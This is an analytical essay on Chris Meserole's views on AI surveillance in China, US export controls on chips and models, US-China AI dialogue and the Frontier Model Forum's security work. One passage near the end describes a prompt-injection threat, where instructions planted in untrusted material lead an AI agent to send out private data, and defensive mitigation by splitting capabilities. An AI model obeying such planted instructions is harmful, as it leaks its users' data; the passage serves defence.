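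The 2019 brief contained a hint of this. Sharp Eyes is named after a party slogan about the sharp eyes of the people. Its apps let residents watch camera feeds and report suspicious behavior, so the program recruits civilians instead of bypassing them.

However, technology may have replaced some secret police. Pei estimates that China's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat (2024). East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a tiny fraction of China's population, and China would need 8.4 million to match that ratio.

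*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that AI is much better at finding a known person than at discovering who is dangerous. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous. The government can require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but then it will miss more of the real threats.

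The fugitive at the concert was easier to find than an unidentified insurgent because the police already had a name and a face. In *Wars of None*, unidentified insurgents are the ones a government most needs to find. Phone records can help by showing whom a known suspect meets, but somebody has to identify the first suspect.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms and half its list would be right. The bigger obstacle is getting data good enough for that accuracy, because a model trained on surveillance data learns how people behave when they know they are being watched. People who fear the state hide what they think, use coded language and leave their phones at home. Local officials play down unrest or exaggerate threats,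 depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance.

Censors have the same trouble. The more a government represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has to train AI on, which Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, calls the "authoritarian data problem." Filters handle predictable phrases well. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live, and WeChat soon blocked a private joke about immortality. Protesters in November 2022 got around the filters by holding up blank sheets of paper. Human censors still decide unclear cases, though AI models that follow context better may take over some of that work. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes the system will fail, but his account of how it works fits the other evidence.

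Surveillance can also provoke the anger it is meant to contain. During the pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting at failing banks. Anastasopoulos and Lian say such abuses contributed to the protests later that year. The Henan case is weak evidence about prediction, because officials chose the targets themselves, but it shows why people stopped trusting the codes.

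Iran is a harder test of the idea that information can replace force. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across the country. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

AI surveillance can still do harm. False alarms restrain a government only if it minds punishing innocent people or fears how others will react. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government treated much of an ethnic group as suspect, so an inaccurate system could still give it grounds to detain people. As Weber argues, governments with far cruder systems than China's can still scare people away from protest.

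### What came of his remedies

Apart from chip controls, the 2019 brief mainly recommended sanctions. It proposed that Washington formally label some governments "digital authoritarian" and punish the companies that supplied them. Washington targeted individual companies and officials instead. Before Meserole testified, the Commerce Department had restricted certain Chinese companies' access to American technology in October 2019 and May 2020. He welcomed new sanctions on Chen. Peterson and Hoffman judged in 2022 that supply chains were too opaque to tell how well such measures were working.

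The brief also called for democratic governments, technology companies and civic groups to agree on a code of conduct covering personal data and manipulation on social media. In 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments backed a narrower, voluntary code on human rights and exports of surveillance technology. In his testimony, Meserole also urged democracies to develop international AI standards. Two years later, Chinese companies were still the only ones proposing facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency.

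His proposals on Xinjiang achieved little:

- **Independent monitors.** He wanted them to inspect both camps and prisons. The UN's human rights chief visited in May 2022 but said that her trip was not an investigation. Her office later found possible crimes against humanity.
- **Muslim-majority allies.** He wanted Washington to press them to speak out. In October 2022 Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar helped to defeat, by 19 votes to 17, a proposal for the UN Human Rights Council even to debate Xinjiang.
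- **The 2022 Beijing Olympics.** He suggested that democracies consider making their participation depend on an end to mass repression. The United States and several allies kept their officials at home but sent their athletes.

Meserole said less about legal limits in the countries that buy the equipment, though these limits have sometimes worked better. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with facial recognition, but the city doesn't use all their features because French law bans real-time recognition. In Ecuador, a new government investigated abuses of the Chinese-built system it had inherited. But such limits last only as long as the government respects them. Myanmar's junta removed the country's protections against warrantless surveillance, and the capital's 335 Huawei cameras now help the authorities find people on the junta's wanted list.

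## How did his views on competition lead towards AI safety?

The 2022 brief that Meserole wrote with four colleagues is mainly a plan for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI, but it also contains proposals for making AI safer. Brandt and colleagues covered four fields:

- **Talent.** The government should collect better data on skilled workers, train more technicians, and find out whether it issues enough visas to skilled foreigners.
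- **Norms and standards.** The State Department should hire people to help set international technical standards, a job that Washington had mostly left to companies.
- **Research.** Public money should go to AI that protects privacy, to new kinds of chips, and to machine learning on quantum computers.
- **Trade and industrial policy.** Export controls on advanced military technology made sense, but Washington relied too much on defensive measures. The Pentagon should buy more commercial technology and develop less of its own.

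The five authors wrote that funding for technical safety research was scarce and often came from private philanthropy. They wanted the National Science Foundation to fund more of it, and American-funded laboratories to take part in exchanges with Chinese researchers. They also called for more frequent expert talks with China about high-risk uses of AI, and for the United States and its partners to set up proper testing for AI-enabled weapons. They argued that talking to China was in America's own interest, because Americans would be safer if Chinese developers thought about the same risks.

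The 2022 brief fits awkwardly with Meserole's 2018 essay, which argued that the main danger was each country's fear of what the other might build. The brief calls for the United States to "outpace China" and warns that a breakthrough in quantum machine learning could let China leap ahead. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to fear American superiority. The brief also recommends public funding for neuromorphic chips and quantum computing, the hardware Meserole had earlier suggested withholding from China.

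Two countries can compete on performance and still help each other avoid accidents. But the two aims are hard to separate completely, because an army will use a weapon sooner and more widely if testing has shown that it works.

### From chips to models

In the July 2023 Brookings webinar, Meserole predicted that this competition would push the US government into AI governance, whether it meant to go there or not. Washington was withholding chips to stop China from training certain models, he said, so it would sooner or later have to close the other routes to those models. He expected it to proceed in this order:

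1. **Investment.** It made little sense to deny China chips while letting Western investors fund Chinese chipmakers and AI startups.
2. **Cloud computing.** A Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country's data center.
3. **Models.** A company that can get hold of a finished model doesn't need to train one. Meserole thought the limits might extend even to open models, which anyone can download. Meta had released one, Llama 2, the day before.
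4. **Assessment before release.** To block dangerous abilities, officials would have to define them and then check new models for them.

The last step would require companies to give the government access to their models, something Washington had long been reluctant to demand. Meserole described this as a consequence of the policy, not as a recommendation, and he wasn't sure how far ahead anyone had thought.

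Within weeks, in August 2023, President Biden signed an order limiting investment, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. Meserole had doubted that officials could define AI for this purpose, whether by technical specifications or by what a system can do, and he used AlphaFold to illustrate the difficulty.

The Treasury defined which AI investments to restrict by the systems' intended use and computing power. Americans may not invest in Chinese AI meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or in any Chinese system trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological). They must report investments in systems trained with more than 10²³. The rules probably wouldn't cover a Chinese AlphaFold, because the original needed far less computing power. So the definition works better than Meserole expected, although a startup can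 still turn to military work after receiving the investment.

Limits on cloud access took more than three years to arrive. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries' purchases of advanced chips and controlled exports of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026 and closed part of the gap. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's reasoning was much like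 Meserole's, in that it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Washington had already restricted models by then. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

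Meserole correctly predicted that export controls would reach AI models, but he expected them to be part of a plan to hold back China. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks suspicion of China was at least part of the motive. The legal basis is also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the government's own export bureau has said that potential access to controlled technology doesn't count as releasing it.

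Open models remain the hardest part. A developer loses control of a model once it publishes it, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at a few points. The leading open models are also now Chinese, so Washington cannot withhold them from China.

Pre-release assessment now exists, but in a weaker form than Meserole described. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's own order, signed on June 2, 2026, sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for giving the government early access. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing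 to lead it. MacCarthy nevertheless thinks the United States has a "de-facto licensing regime", because officials have shown they can use export controls to decide who gets a model.

The forecast was good overall, especially on the merging of security policy with AI governance. Its main weakness was the assumption that Washington would stick to its goal. The Trump administration loosened the limits on chip sales to China in January 2026, ten months before it tightened the limits on renting chips abroad.

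### Regulation and innovation

An audience member at the webinar asked whether regulation would slow the United States down in its competition with China. Meserole said he had "exceedingly strong views" on this and called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. He argued that good rules could make AI more accountable without stopping companies from innovating. He said they would also help the United States win allies by letting it offer other countries a better model of governance than China's.

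He gave no example of a rule that improved safety without reducing speed, so the first half of this argument is mostly assertion. The Anthropic episode gives some support to the second half. MacCarthy argues that other countries will hesitate to give up Chinese models after seeing American ones become unavailable overnight. The government had intervened very unpredictably, and an established process for assessing models might have prevented that.

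Meserole expected little from Congress. He thought it might require political advertisers to disclose AI-generated images, or developers to certify that they had tested their systems, but ruled out anything as broad as the European Union's AI Act. He expected agencies to stretch their existing powers, which fairly describes what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

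Meserole thought an agreement on nuclear command and control offered the best chance of a breakthrough with China. The day before the webinar, a Chinese speaker had told the UN Security Council that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Meserole doubted that the speaker would have said so without some form of approval from Xi Jinping's government.

He was proved right sixteen months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman gives part of the credit to unofficial experts, who kept talking when formal contacts had broken down. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack or advise a leader on how to respond.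 That is narrower than Patricia Kim's description of it, in the same collection, as excluding AI from nuclear command and control. The statement also includes no way to check compliance.

Progress since then has been mostly procedural. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that the two governments were about to begin an official dialogue on AI. He suggested they start by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement.

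Meserole also wanted communication channels for military crises. He cited the 2019 drone attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq, after which nobody was sure for a time where the drones had come from. Such uncertainty could start or widen a war, and he expected more of it as weapons became more autonomous. He pointed out that Turkey, Israel, Brazil and India could also build and sell such weapons, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

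### Talking to Tsinghua

Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. This is very probably the dialogue Meserole organized, although his Frontier Model Forum biography doesn't name Tsinghua.

Four other participants wrote Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which gives an idea of what the two sides discuss, but not of Meserole's own opinions. Melanie Sisson, who also worked on the 2022 brief, divides an AI-related military crisis into a cause, an action, its effects and the other side's response. She says nobody can yet estimate how likely such crises are, so the two governments would have to agree on another way to decide which to address first. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the two militaries exchange testing principles and procedures but not code. This might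 avoid some of the difficulty with safety cooperation, because each side would learn how carefully the other tests its weapons without getting help to build them.

Xiao Qian, writing from the Chinese side, calls the AI rivalry a security dilemma, as Meserole had in 2018. But she says China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain it. That is a problem for Meserole's mixed remedy, because the controls feed the mistrust that the information channels are supposed to reduce.

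### What the Forum does

Meserole now works on cooperation between American companies. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole described its work to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. Meserole told the subcommittee that many tests of hacking ability had become too easy, because the best models all scored near the top. He wanted harder tests based on realistic attacks, and studies of how much a model improves its users' performance.

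The Forum also works on safety frameworks, in which a company sets out the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In February 2026 it published a report on managing hacking risks within these frameworks, and in June it published advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Meserole described the danger of an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages to the outside world. An attacker could plant instructions in the untrusted material that get the agent to send the data out. For riskier uses, developers can ensure no single agent has all three abilities, although this makes agents less useful.

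All six members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. It covers chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as well as hacking.

### Are the members working together against Chinese copying?

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese rivals of doing it to American models on a huge scale and against their terms of service. Meserole calls this adversarial distillation and warns that it passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone who downloads the copy can misuse it.

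Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, welcomed this as "a strong first step" in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

Meserole gave a more modest account two months later. In a transcript published in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Meserole says that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all. He asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may say to each other.

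In the same hearing he revised his 2023 estimate that Chinese developers were two or three years behind. He said foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months, but the gap had shrunk to about four to six months. He thought distillation was part of the reason, which may well be true, but a shrinking gap doesn't prove it. In the Brookings collection, Ryan Hass points instead to China's engineers, its state funding, and the drive for self-reliance that American controls intensified.

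### How much of the connection has he stated?

Meserole told Congress that he joined the Forum because, as AI became more powerful, the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for companies to tell them about its capabilities and risks. He said that ChatGPT, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model and Mythos had each surprised policymakers but not experts.

In his testimony, Meserole mentioned neither the security dilemma nor his earlier work on China, so tracing the views he gave there back to the 2018 essay is an inference. In that essay he also worried about how powerful AI would become, and he proposed channels for sharing information. The Track II dialogue seems to connect the essay and the testimony, since it dealt with safety and testing.

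In 2018 he wanted rival governments to learn more about each other's technology, whereas the Forum's channels connect American companies with one another and with their own government. He now also wants to stop foreign rivals from copying American models through distillation. These positions are compatible, because a country can let a rival know how capable its models are without letting the rival copy them. Still, his public concern has moved from reassuring China to protecting American models from it.

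His job as head of the Forum may explain some of the change. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he told the subcommittee that he would not argue for particular policies. When a congressman asked whether the United States needed a strategy for open models, he said he couldn't speak to that. So his statements in that role are a poor guide to what he thinks about China policy as a whole.

### Can an industry body do the job?

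The best argument for the Forum is that its members see attacks on their models first and know what unreleased systems can do. Meserole argues that building on relationships that companies already trust is faster than setting up new institutions. It is also a point in the Forum's favor that fierce competitors have agreed to warn each other about dangers.

But the Forum can't make anyone cooperate. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner pointed out that Anthropic had let others strengthen their defenses before it released Mythos widely, though no law required it to. He thought it dangerous to rely on the next company doing the same. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred the voluntary approach because he wanted defenders to get new models quickly. Google belongs to the Forum, but its witness, Sandra Joyce, said AI was too important not to regulate. Magaziner's argument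 is stronger, because a voluntary system is weakest against the company most likely to cause harm.

The Forum has even less influence over Chinese developers, none of which is a member. China has its own safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. The two organizations could in principle compare testing methods. But work against distillation makes the Forum look less neutral, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already describes its members as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors.

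Governments have more leverage. MacCarthy proposes requiring cloud providers and websites that distribute AI models to confirm that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. The Forum could help design those tests, but only a government could require Chinese models to pass them.
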